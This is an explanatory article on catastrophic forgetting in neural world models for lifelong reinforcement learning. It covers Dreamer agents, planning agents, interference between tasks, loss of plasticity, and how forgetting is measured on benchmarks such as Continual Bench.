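# Catastrophic forgetting in learned world models and its consequences for lifelong reinforcement learning

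## What is a learned world model, and what does it mean for one to forget?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the next state of an agent's environment, and usually the reward, from the current state and a possible action. If the model is accurate, the agent can test actions in it instead of in the environment. But training on new experience changes the network, which can make its predictions worse for environments and tasks it used to predict accurately. Researchers call a large loss of accuracy of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

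The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* traces the deep-learning version of the idea to Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained agents entirely inside an environment simulated by a neural network, then transferred the learned behaviour to the actual environment. The term "world model" now also covers systems that render video or simulate scenes. In reinforcement learning it has a narrower meaning, a learned model of the environment that an agent uses to choose or practise its actions. *DreamerNav*, for example, applies world models to robot navigation in busy indoor spaces.

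### The terms, in one kitchen

A household robot might spend its first month in a kitchen, where it has to put dirty mugs into the dishwasher, and its second in a living room.

The *state* is the full situation at one moment: where the mug is, whether the dishwasher door is open, how the arm is bent. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as closing its gripper. The *reward* is a number that arrives after each action, say 1 when a mug lands in the rack and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The *return* adds up the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

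$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The robot therefore does slightly better by taking the shorter route to the dishwasher. The *value* of a state is the return the robot can expect from it under its current policy. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

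The robot never sees the whole state. Its camera shows one closed cupboard door, and three other doors in the kitchen look the same. To know where it is, it has to combine the current image with some record of what came before. Most of the components described below are there to build that record.

A *model-free* robot adjusts its policy or its value estimates directly from what happened when it acted, which takes a lot of experience. Murphy notes that strong model-free methods for Atari games use millions of frames, many days of continuous play, to reach scores that people reach in minutes. OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A *model-based* robot also learns a model of which states follow from its actions and which states bring reward, and uses it to choose how to act. This reduces the experience it needs, but the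 policy can reach states that the data never covered, where the model's outputs are unreliable, and then learn from the model's errors. Model-based agents therefore usually alternate between improving the model and collecting more data with the improved policy.

### How Dreamer works

Most studies of forgetting in world models build on Dreamer, a family of model-based agents. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, DreamerV3, which has three networks: the world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates future return.

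At each time step the world model does the following.

1. The sequence model updates a memory vector, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action. This vector can carry the fact that the dishwasher behind the robot is already open.
2. The encoder compresses the new camera image $x_t$, read together with $h_t$, into a short code $z_t$.
3. The dynamics predictor guesses that code from the memory vector alone, without the image. Its guess is $\hat{z}_t$.
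4. A reward head predicts the reward, and a continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on or ends here.
5. The decoder tries to redraw the image.

The memory vector and the code together make up the *latent state*, the model's compact internal description of the situation. The dynamics predictor makes this a model of the world rather than just an image compressor. When there is no image, its prediction replaces the code, so the network can still run forward step by step.

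Training compares these outputs with recorded experience. One part of the loss penalises errors in the predicted images, rewards and continuation flags. A second part pulls the dynamics predictor's prediction towards the encoder's code, and a third, at a tenth of the weight, pulls the code towards the prediction so that codes stay predictable. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping the latent state, performance depended mainly on image reconstruction and much less on predicting reward and value. A Dreamer-style robot can therefore learn many things about a kitchen that are unrelated to mugs.

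The actor and critic learn from *imagined rollouts*. The agent takes a recorded moment, encodes it, and lets the actor and the world model continue from there: the actor picks an action, the model supplies the next latent state, reward and continuation flag, and so on for about 15 steps. Since a mug may reach the rack much later than that, the critic's estimate $v$ fills in the rest. The target at each imagined step is

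$$R_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

where $c_t$ is the continuation flag and λ sets how far to rely on the rollout and how far on the critic. At the last step the target is simply the critic's estimate. The actor's update makes an action more likely if it led to a higher target than the critic had estimated, and less likely if it led to a lower one. Every reward in that calculation is a prediction. Recorded rewards do reach the critic, which also trains on stored real sequences at a lower weight, but the actor practises only on what the model generates.

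While the robot is acting, Dreamer samples actions directly from the actor, without lookahead. The world model still runs because the actor takes the latent state as input, not the camera image. A change in the encoder can therefore disrupt the actor's behaviour even when the actor's weights stay the same.

### The loop and the replay buffer

Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the procedure to three repeated steps: training the world model on stored experience, training the policy inside the world model, and running the policy in the real task to add new episodes to the store. In DreamerV3, all three happen at the same time.

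The agent draws its training batches from this store, called the *replay buffer*. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the 2023 preprint on DreamerV3 by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, gives default settings of 5 million time steps for the buffer and 16 sequences of 64 steps for each batch. A batch starts with fresh sequences, and older ones chosen uniformly at random fill the rest. In the Minecraft experiments, the agent trained on 32 stored steps for every step it took in the game. Replay therefore lets the agent learn much more from each real action, and it also mixes older experience into every update.

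The size of the buffer determines how much older experience it can hold. The Minecraft runs lasted 100 million steps, so by the end a 5-million-step buffer could hold a twentieth of what the agent had seen. That does little harm in a single game, where late experience covers most of what early experience covered. It does more harm to the robot that has moved from the kitchen to the living room. Dreamer's standard buffer is *first-in-first-out* (FIFO), so it discards its oldest contents when full. Kessler and colleagues point out that such a buffer eventually loses the earlier tasks altogether. The kitchen is then missing from both the model's training data and the starting points of the imagined rollouts, so the actor stops practising there too.

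DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with one fixed set of hyperparameters, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. This shows that one configuration can work across many tasks, but it is no evidence that one agent can learn 150 skills in a row and keep them. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model across domains as future research.

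Dreamer 4, the next generation, learns without interacting with the real environment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it was the first agent to obtain Minecraft diamonds purely from offline experience, with a policy that improved through imagination. Murphy puts the training data at 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Because this dataset is fixed, no new experience arrives during training, and forgetting becomes a concern only if someone trains the model further.

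### Agents that plan instead

A world model can also serve an agent that has no actor. Such an agent, called a *planning agent*, searches the model's predictions each time it has to act. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard search procedure called the cross-entropy method. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, runs each one through the model and adds up the rewards. It keeps the best few, draws a new batch clustered around them, and repeats this several times. The agent then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

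Murphy calls this decision-time planning and Dreamer's approach background planning. Decision-time planning is slower because the agent searches before every movement instead of getting an action directly from a learned actor. But a planning agent can switch tasks without retraining if it is given the new reward function, because its predictions about how objects move apply to both mugs and cushions. The boundary between the two kinds of agent is not sharp. PlaNet, Dreamer's direct ancestor, was a planning agent, and the later system TD-MPC uses a learned policy to suggest some of the action sequences that its search evaluates.

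Which parts of an agent can forget a skill depends on where the skill is stored. Liu and colleagues observe that a planner "usually has no trainable parameters", so new training cannot damage it. If a robot that uses such a planner can no longer load the dishwasher, and neither the kitchen nor the reward function has changed, the fault is in the world model. In a Dreamer agent, the fault could be in the world model, the actor or the critic.

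### Three things a robot can lose

The problem of catastrophic forgetting is older than world models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on addition facts that involve a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the facts that involve a two. After a single learning trial on the twos, the network no longer answered the ones correctly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets, got worse at first. Their other experiments showed that the forgetting depended on the order of training. A network trained on two lists of word pairs together learned both without difficulty, and it forgot the first list only when it was trained on the second afterward. The new training had changed the connection weights that stored the old answers.

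An addition network has one kind of output, so it can forget only one thing, but for the robot in the living room, "forgetting" can mean at least three different losses.

- **Predictive accuracy.** Given a kitchen image and the action "pull the handle", the model now predicts the wrong next state or the wrong reward.
- **Behaviour.** Back in the kitchen, the policy chooses different and worse actions than it did in the first month.
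- **Measured return.** The robot collects less reward there than before.

Return is the easiest of these to record, and most studies report it, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A drop could come from bad predictions or from a damaged actor. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) points out that the score by itself "cannot distinguish a forgotten representation from a forgotten behavior", and reports agents whose actors lost a skill that their world models still covered. A steady return is not conclusive either, because the model may have become useless for the cupboards that the mug routine never touches. Behaviour can also change with little effect on return. If a robot now takes 17 steps where it once took 15, its return falls only from 0.86 to 0.84.

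### What makes the setting lifelong

In ordinary supervised learning, shuffling all the facts together is a simple fix for the ones-and-twos problem. Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARROW* why a reinforcement learner often cannot do this. Its data arrive as a stream, earlier tasks may not reliably recur, and the environment itself may change. The robot gets a month of data from the kitchen and then a month from the living room, and nobody can mix the two evenly in advance.

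Experiments usually train the agent on a sequence of tasks. Kessler and colleagues give the agent a fixed number of interactions with each task before moving it to the next, and they keep testing it on every task so far. The agent should learn new tasks well (*plasticity*) and remain good at the old ones (*stability*). Ideally, what it learned from earlier tasks should also help it learn later ones faster (*forward transfer*). Plasticity and stability conflict because learning a new task changes weights that the old tasks depend on.

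Much of the difficulty would go away if someone always told the robot which room it was in. One could then train a separate agent for each task and use the task's label to select the right one, which Liu and colleagues call "a very strong baseline." But a lifelong agent may get no label and no warning of a change. Methods that need neither are *task-agnostic*.

Researchers disagree about what should be allowed to change between tasks. Kessler and colleagues give every task its own states and dynamics. Liu and colleagues hold the dynamics fixed for the agent's whole life and vary only the rewards and starting points. There is good reason to fix the dynamics, because no single model can predict two different outcomes for the same input and action, however well it retains what it learned. If the robot's only input is its distance from the doorway, for example, rolling forward two metres ends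 against a counter in the kitchen but on open carpet in the living room. Poor kitchen predictions would then reflect contradictory data. With a camera that can tell the rooms apart, one set of weights could in principle predict both outcomes, and losing the ability to predict one of them would be forgetting. Forgetting can still occur under fixed dynamics, because a new job sends the robot to new places and so changes the training data.

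Retention matters because old situations can come back. A robot that never returned to the kitchen would lose nothing by forgetting it. In most test sequences, the agent trains on each task once and is only evaluated on it afterwards. Alyahya and colleagues also ran a version that goes through all the tasks twice within the same total budget, so they could measure how performance recovers when the agent returns to an old task.

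## Why does training on a stream of new experience erase earlier predictions?

McCloskey and Cohen's addition network forgot how to add one because training it to add two changed weights that both tasks used. Researchers call this *interference*, and it can occur in any neural network whose predictions share weights.

### The size of the side effect

Suppose a network $f$ with weights $w$ already predicts the right outcome at an old input A. It now takes one training step on a new input B, whose correct answer is $y_B$. If the loss is half the squared error, the prediction at A changes by approximately

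$$\Delta f(A) \approx -\alpha\,\big(f(B)-y_B\big)\,\langle \nabla_w f(A),\, \nabla_w f(B)\rangle$$

Here α is the step size and $f(B)-y_B$ is the error at B. The gradient $\nabla_w f(A)$ measures how strongly the prediction at A responds to each weight. The inner product multiplies the gradients at A and B entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when both predictions respond to the same weights in the same way. The formula does not include the correct answer at A, so nothing in the update preserves the old prediction.

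*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) uses this formula to describe what a network would need to forget nothing. The inner product would have to be non-zero when A and B are the same input, so that the network can correct its errors, and zero whenever they differ. A lookup table meets both conditions because each input has its own entry, but a robot using one would learn nothing about blue mugs from handling red ones. Networks generalise through the same overlap that makes them forget, so Lan and colleagues require only that the inner product be close to zero for dissimilar inputs.

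### An example with two weights

The smallest case of forgetting is a linear model with two weights, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Input A is (1, 1) with target 1, and input B is (1, 0) with target 2. The table shows what happens when the model trains on one input until its error is zero, then on the other.

| Training so far | Weights | Prediction at A (target 1) | Prediction at B (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
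| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 |
| A, B, A | (1.25, −0.25) | 1 | 1.25 |
| A, B, A, B | (2, −0.25) | 1.75 | 2 |
| Alternation continued indefinitely | (2, −1) | 1 | 2 |

Training on A raises both weights equally, because both of its inputs are 1. Training on B then moves only the first weight, because B's second input is 0. That weight rises from 0.5 to 2, which raises the prediction at A from 1 to 2.5. In a linear model, the gradient of a prediction with respect to the weights is the input, so the gradients at A and B have an inner product of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first step on B raises both predictions by 0.15.

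The model can fit both facts exactly with the weights (2, −1). Training on B alone never reaches those weights because B is predicted correctly whenever the first weight is 2, and training stops at the nearest such point. Alternating between A and B does converge to (2, −1). The error on A after each round of training on B is half what it was the round before, falling from 1.5 to 0.75 to 0.375. Fitting both facts at once by least squares would give (2, −1) directly, but only if the learner had kept some record of A.

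*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron et al., 2022) proves an upper limit on forgetting in linear models with more weights than the data requires. If such a model trains on $T$ tasks in $d$ dimensions in the same order $k$ times, its forgetting is at most $T^2\min(1/\sqrt{k},\, d/k)$. This limit falls as the tasks repeat, but a robot that never returns to a kitchen it trained in doesn't get that benefit.

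A single formula can also cover a whole run of training on B. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, give the total change at the old inputs as

$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,r_B$$

where $K_{AB}$ holds the inner products between old and new gradients, $K_{BB}$ holds those among the new ones, $r_B$ is the error on the new data before training starts, and λ is an optional penalty for moving away from the old weights. In the two-weight example, both inner products are 1, the error is −1.5 and there is no penalty, so the change is +1.5, as in the table. Everything in the formula is available before training on B begins.

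The formula is exact when only a linear output layer is learning. In a deep network it is approximate, because the gradients change during training. Hidekel and Raviv still found that the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99) on two standard image-classification sequences. They also found that one to six patterns of change across the old outputs accounted for 50–90% of the forgetting, so interference in these networks was far from random. But unlike an image classifier, a world model influences which input it receives next.

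### The agent's own behaviour changes the data

An agent uses its world model to choose or practise actions, and those actions determine what it observes. As Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, the data can therefore change even when the environment does not. A robot new to a kitchen bumps into chairs and opens the wrong cupboards. A few weeks later, it drives straight from the sink to the dishwasher. The physics of the kitchen has not changed, but nearly all the new training data comes from one strip of floor, and every update on that data can disturb predictions about the rest of the room.

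*Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a small grid world where an agent had to find the shortest way around a barrier. The agent began with random moves that covered much of the grid, then gradually kept to the best routes. A neural world model trained along the way became wrong about places the agent had stopped visiting. Unless the model retrained on everything the agent had seen, its predictions were so poor that the agent's performance stayed near zero. The agent's policy and value estimates were separate from the world model and learned in the same way throughout, so the difference came from the model.

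In another test, the same researchers removed the agent and trained a network to learn one fixed function, $y = \sin(2\pi x^2)$, from a stream of examples. The inputs had the same long-run distribution in every version of the stream, but in some versions the stream stayed in one region for a while before drifting to the next. The longer it stayed, the larger the network's error on a test set that covered all the regions. Since only the order of the data varied, the order must have caused the larger error.

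A new task has the same effect, but more suddenly. When the reward changes from mugs to cushions, the robot leaves the kitchen the same day.

### The latent state moves under everything that reads it

A change in Dreamer's encoder affects the dynamics predictor, the reward head and the actor, because all three read the same latent state. Suppose the encoder represents a mug in the kitchen rack by the number 2, and the reward head multiplies this by 0.5 to predict a reward of 1. After a month of living-room training, the encoder gives 3 for the same image, so the reward head predicts 1.5 although its weight is still 0.5. If training still includes kitchen data, the head can lower its weight to 1/3 and predict 1 again. Nijjer observed both outcomes in a Dreamer agent, where heads that kept training with the encoder adapted to its changes and frozen heads got worse.

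With a fixed encoder and a linear output layer, the inner product in the interference formula is the overlap between the codes for A and B, so two inputs that activate different units do not interfere. Lan and colleagues show that learning the encoder adds a second term, which depends on how steeply each unit responds to a change in its input. A tanh unit responds most steeply at its midpoint, where its output is zero. It can therefore contribute nothing to the kitchen's code and still carry changes from living-room training into kitchen predictions, so giving each room its own active units is not enough to prevent interference.

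*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the encoder matters. A simulated robot arm learned three or four tasks in a row, the last of which combined the earlier ones. The paper compared TD-MPC2, a world model with a single dynamics network, with PWM, which is modular. For each task, PWM adds three new dynamics networks and freezes the old ones, while a router learns how to mix them.

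When the encoder kept learning, PWM did no better than TD-MPC2, even though PWM's old dynamics networks were frozen. Zhou and colleagues then gave both systems the same frozen encoder, trained on demonstrations of all the tasks. PWM's forgetting score fell to 3.85, compared with 34.97 for TD-MPC2. These scores are calculated from returns scaled so that 100 matches a scripted expert. Freezing the dynamics networks protected old skills only once the encoder stopped changing the networks' inputs. A lifelong agent could not have had this encoder, because the demonstrations included tasks the agent had not yet met.

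Forgetting also depended on what changed. DreamerV3's average forgetting score was 5.94 when the scene stayed the same and the actions changed, 11.79 when the objects' appearance changed, and 30.12 when both changed. Zhou and colleagues explain that a new appearance disturbs the encoder directly and then affects the dynamics through the latent state. TD-MPC2 forgot more than DreamerV3 in all three conditions. They attribute this difference to DreamerV3's image decoder, which encourages the latent state to keep details of the scene that the current task does not need. This is plausible, but the two systems also differ in other ways, such as DreamerV3's recurrent memory, which TD-MPC2 lacks.

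### When no single model fits

The explanation so far assumes that some set of weights would fit both the old and the new data. In the two-weight example, such weights exist only because A and B differ in their second input. Without that input, A and B would be the same input with two different targets. The best single prediction would be 1.5, and alternating the data would keep moving the one remaining weight back and forth between 1 and 2.

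The robot that knew only its distance from the doorway had the same problem. Liu and colleagues, in 2025 work on planning agents, call this case *task-indexed dynamics*. In their example, each task has a box on a line, and the same push from the same position moves the box differently in different tasks. A model therefore needs some context, such as a task label, to predict the result in each task. Under *unified dynamics*, the state also describes where in the world the agent is, so the boxes are in different states and one model can predict how each of them moves.

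Such conflicts can get into a benchmark by accident. Continual World, a sequence of robot-arm tasks, puts the positions of a door handle and a drawer handle in the same input slots. When the gripper pulls, the door handle swings in an arc and the drawer handle slides in a straight line. Liu and colleagues note that the problem was not obvious in the original experiments, which used model-free agents with task labels and separate output heads. A world model without labels would appear to forget the door as it learned the drawer, and no method of protecting its weights could fix that. In their own benchmark, Continual Bench, they arranged six tasks in a circle within one shared space, so that location distinguishes the objects.

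When a robot's motors weaken or a joint stiffens, its dynamics change, and the old predictions that are now wrong should be discarded. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent that monitors its world model's prediction error and treats a sudden rise above the recent baseline as a sign that the dynamics have shifted. The agent then discards old experience from the replay buffer but keeps the learned representation. This was the most effective response in the paper's experiments, because a buffer full of outdated experience slows recovery. An agent that protects all its old predictions equally would do badly after such a change.

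The layout can also change while the rules stay the same. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) call the rules the behavioural context and the layout the physical context. They trained world models in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the other rooms without further training. Prediction errors grew in the new rooms when the input was the agent's position and direction. The errors were much more stable when the input was the distance to nearby obstacles, but this input suits the test unusually well because it barely changes from room to room. The latent states that TD-MPC learned did not reliably transfer to the new rooms.

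This experiment measured generalisation, but it is also relevant to forgetting because, by the interference formula, the change at A is proportional to the error at B. A model that already predicts the living room well has small errors there, so its updates are small and do less damage to its predictions about the kitchen.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also keep its old predictions but become unable to learn new ones. Dohare and colleagues call a network's declining ability to learn from new data *loss of plasticity*, and they distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting. If A and B are the same input in the interference formula, the inner product becomes the squared length of B's gradient, which determines how much one step corrects the error at B. Forgetting comes from too much overlap between different inputs, while loss of plasticity occurs when the network barely responds to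 its errors on the new input.

*SingularClip* (2026) reviews three ways this can happen. Some neurons become dormant, meaning they activate for almost no inputs, and the gradients through them vanish. Optimisers such as Adam scale their steps using averages of past gradients, which can be misleading after the task changes. In networks with normalisation layers, the weights tend to grow during training, so each step has less and less effect.

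Dohare and colleagues showed that networks can lose their ability to learn by training them on a long series of image tasks. In each task, the network had to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so lower scores on them meant that the network had become worse at learning. Networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, and sometimes worse. In a second experiment, a standard model-free algorithm learned to control a simulated ant-like robot. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the friction of the floor stayed constant. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Continually reinitialising a small fraction of little-used neurons, combined with a slight penalty on large weights, largely prevented the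 decline.

There is less evidence on world models. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, studied *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit early data and then learn poorly from later data. They worked mainly with MBPO, a model-based agent for simulated robot control, in environments that never changed. When they updated its world model five or ten times as often as usual, the agent performed significantly worse. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks, which helps model-free agents, made MBPO worse. But at ten times the usual update rate, resetting the last two hidden layers of the world model every 20,000 steps improved performance on three of four tasks.

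This suggests that a world model can lose some of its ability to learn just because the policy improves, though the effect may be small at sensible settings. When Qiao and colleagues partly reset DreamerV2's dynamics predictor and used each version's best update rate, the mean score over 20 control tasks rose only from 765 to 786, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Experiments on short sequences of tasks have shown little sign of lost plasticity, a reduced ability to learn new tasks. In the 2025 experiments by Liu and colleagues, every planning agent learned each of six tasks well while training on it, even if it later forgot the task. In the robot-arm benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that DreamerV3 learned the final task faster than it would have from scratch, with average forward-transfer scores between 15.54 and 24.52. TD-MPC2 scored 16.76 when only the actions changed, but −1.88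 when the objects' appearance changed and 1.54 when both did. The scores near zero could reflect lost plasticity, or the model may have had nothing useful to carry over. The benchmark used freshly initialised output heads for each new task, so it could reveal lost plasticity only in the shared parts of the model.

Six tasks are few compared with the 2,000 in the image experiment, and results from other networks give reason to expect problems after more tasks. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports plasticity loss in transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters trained on a series of languages. The loss began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. It also appeared when the mix of languages stayed constant. However, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks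 can preserve plasticity when the data changes gradually. If that holds for world models, the robot's slowly improving route through the kitchen would do less harm to its ability to learn than the sudden move to the living room.

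## How is forgetting in a world model measured, and how much do unprotected models lose?

Researchers measure forgetting by testing an agent on a task just after it has learned it and again after it has trained on something else. They can compare the agent's return, the world model's prediction error on recorded transitions from the old task, or the output of a single component.

### Scores on old tasks

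Returns from different tasks need a common scale before anyone can average them. Alyahya and colleagues rescale a return $p$ to

$$q = \frac{p - p_{\text{random}}}{p_{\text{alone}} - p_{\text{random}}}$$

so that a random agent scores 0 and an agent that trained on that task alone scores 1. Suppose a household robot learns to load mugs, then to arrange cushions, then to fold laundry, and its owner tests it on every task so far at the end of each month.

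| Task | After mugs | After cushions | After laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cushions | | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Laundry | | | 0.7 |

Four measures summarise such a record. In their formulas, $T$ is the number of tasks, $q_i(k)$ is the score on task $i$ after training on task $k$, and $m_i$ is the lowest score on task $i$ in any test after training on that task ended. $S_i$ is the agent's average score while it trains on task $i$, and $S_i^{\text{alone}}$ is the same average for an agent that starts from scratch. In the example, $S_i$ is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55 for the three tasks, and $S_i^{\text{alone}}$ is 0.5 for each.

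| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i q_i(T)$ | (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.60 |
| Average forgetting | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \left(q_i(i) - q_i(T)\right)$ | (0.4 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 = 0.20 |
| Worst-case accuracy | $\frac{1}{T}\left(q_T(T) + \sum_{i<T} m_i\right)$ | (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.53 |
| Forward transfer | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \frac{S_i - S_i^{\text{alone}}}{S_i^{\text{alone}}}$ | (0 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.10 |

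Worst-case accuracy is lower than average performance here because the mug score dropped to 0.3 before partly recovering. Average forgetting uses only the final test, so the dip doesn't affect it. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the loss over every later test, which makes the loss on mugs 0.5 rather than 0.4.

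A second robot that never learned anything might score 0.05 on every test. Its average forgetting would be 0, better than the first robot's 0.20, but its average performance would be only 0.05.

Alyahya and colleagues found an example of this when they trained agents on six Atari games in a row. TES-SAC, a model-free agent, had a median forgetting score of 0.192, while DreamerV3 with a first-in-first-out buffer scored 2.263. Scores can exceed 1 because the scale's upper reference point was the researchers' own agent, which DreamerV3 far outperformed on some games. Yet both agents finished at about the level of random play, with average performance of −0.010 for TES-SAC and −0.029 for DreamerV3. TES-SAC had the lower forgetting score because it had barely learned the games, whereas DreamerV3 had learned them and then forgotten them.

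Averaging can also hide a loss on one task if another improves. If training on laundry raised the mug score by 0.4 and lowered the cushion score by 0.4, average forgetting would be zero. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) criticises the usual metrics for combining the loss of old knowledge with *backward transfer*, the improvement of old skills through new learning. Confusingly, Zhou and colleagues call forgetting "backward transfer", so lower scores are better in their results.

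When an agent trains on each task a second time, researchers can also measure *recovery*, its score at the end of the second round divided by its score at the end of the first. DreamerV3's median recovery on the Atari games was 0.729, so a second round of training did not restore its earlier score. This ratio is unreliable for an agent that learned little in the first round, because the divisor is close to zero. TES-SAC's median was 0.140, but the middle half of its runs ranged from −2.060 to 0.401.

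### Prediction error on old transitions

A more direct test of a world model uses recorded transitions from an old task. The tester gives the model each recorded state and action, compares its prediction with the state that followed, and averages the squared errors. Ideally, these transitions are held out from training so the model cannot score well by memorising them. The test needs no actor or planner, so a rise in error cannot come from a damaged policy.

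Measuring forgetting requires a measurement from before the new training. Mesbah and Wu found large errors in rooms where their models had never trained, and a model that had forgotten such a room could produce the same errors. Some of the error was also unavoidable, because when the layout changed, models given only the agent's position and direction had no information about where the new obstacles were. To compare errors across rooms, Mesbah and Wu used the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the error in a room and the error in the training room. The same scale would suit a before-and-after test, in which a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 on kitchen data would count as 1, whatever the units.

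A low average error does not guarantee that the model is still useful. If the robot's model remains accurate about walls and cupboards but misplaces the mug's handle by two centimetres, the average error hardly changes, but the gripper misses. The choice of transitions used to measure error also matters, because recordings of a skilled robot include few of the awkward positions it might reach after its behaviour has deteriorated.

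Forgetting is also harder to measure in models that predict their own latent states, because the encoder changes during training. Predictions stored earlier in training are no longer valid targets, and comparing new predictions with new codes can be misleading, since an encoder that gave every image the same code would make prediction trivially accurate. Testers can avoid this problem with a Dreamer model by decoding its predictions into images, but TD-MPC2 has no decoder, so they would have to check its predicted rewards or train a separate readout.

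### Tests of single components

Fang and colleagues measured forgetting in a *world action model*, a network that predicts future video and the robot actions that go with it. They fine-tuned the model on ten simulated robot-arm tasks in sequence, with no protection against forgetting. They tested action prediction by giving the model real video from an earlier task, having it infer the actions, and running those actions in the simulator. They tested video prediction by giving it the real actions and comparing its predicted frames with the real ones. For each ability, they calculated the share of the original score that remained after training on later tasks.

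The model kept only 8% of its score for inferring actions but 78% of its score for predicting video. It still generated a fluent video of the first task, so a researcher who looked only at the video would have thought the model remembered its old tasks. The actions it generated with that video failed when the researchers ran them.

However, the two percentages are not directly comparable. The action score was a success rate, which falls to zero when the robot always fails. The video score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure on which even poor images score above zero. If the original score was 30 decibels, for example, keeping 78% of it would mean a fall to 23.4 decibels, a 4.6-fold increase in squared error. Video prediction may therefore have deteriorated more than the 78% figure suggests.

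Component tests can also make the whole agent look better than it is. Fang and colleagues gave the model real data at each step, so its errors could not compound as they would in a long imagined rollout. A component that works well on its recorded inputs may also fail once another component changes those inputs. Nijjer separately tested the reward, value and continuation predictions and the actor in a Dreamer agent, which revealed that behaviour had deteriorated while the model's knowledge was intact.

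### Continual Bench

Liu and colleagues designed Continual Bench so that a drop in an agent's success could be attributed to its world model. A simulated robot arm learns six tasks at different places around one table. The state is a list of 26 numbers, including separate entries for the button, door handle, window handle, faucet handle, peg and block, so one set of physical rules covers everything on the table. The tasks come in the order pick-place, button-press, door-open, peg-unplug, window-close and faucet-close. Liu and colleagues chose this order to maximize the change in the training data by putting consecutive tasks as far apart as possible.

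All the model-based agents used the same planner, which searched 15 steps ahead and had no weights to train. At each change of task, the planner received the new reward function. The agents therefore did not have to learn or remember rewards, only how the arm and the objects move. They differed in how they trained their world models:

- *Fine-tuning* used all the data from the current task and discarded it when the task changed.
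- *Synaptic intelligence* also used only current data, but penalised changes to weights that had mattered for earlier tasks.
- *Coreset* kept a uniform random sample of 10,000 observations from everything seen so far.
- *Perfect memory* kept all the data and trained on all of it.
- The *online agent*, the researchers' own method, updated a linear model over fixed features after every step.

The first four used an ordinary four-layer neural network. Liu and colleagues also trained model-free agents based on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. Two of these agents used protective methods absent from the model-based comparison: elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, and PackNet, which reserves and freezes a share of the network for each task.

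The benchmark reports two measures. Average performance is the success rate over all six tasks at the end of training. *Regret* is the average shortfall from perfect success on the current task during training:

$$\text{Regret} = \frac{1}{W}\int_0^W \left(1 - p_{\text{current}}(t)\right)dt$$

where $W$ is the total number of steps and $p_{\text{current}}(t)$ is the success rate at step $t$ on the task the agent is then learning. Regret shows how well an agent learns each task as it arrives, and average performance shows what it can still do at the end.

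| Agent | Training method | Average performance (%) | Regret (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Fine-tuning | 24.86 | 37.74 |
| Model-based | Synaptic intelligence | 39.96 | 33.57 |
| Model-based | Coreset | 61.83 | 30.83 |
| Model-based | Perfect memory | 73.09 | 30.95 |
| Model-based | Online agent | 72.93 | 27.62 |
| Model-free | Fine-tuning | 0.69 | 67.68 |
| Model-free | EWC | 31.45 | 77.38 |
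| Model-free | PackNet | 41.72 | 78.50 |
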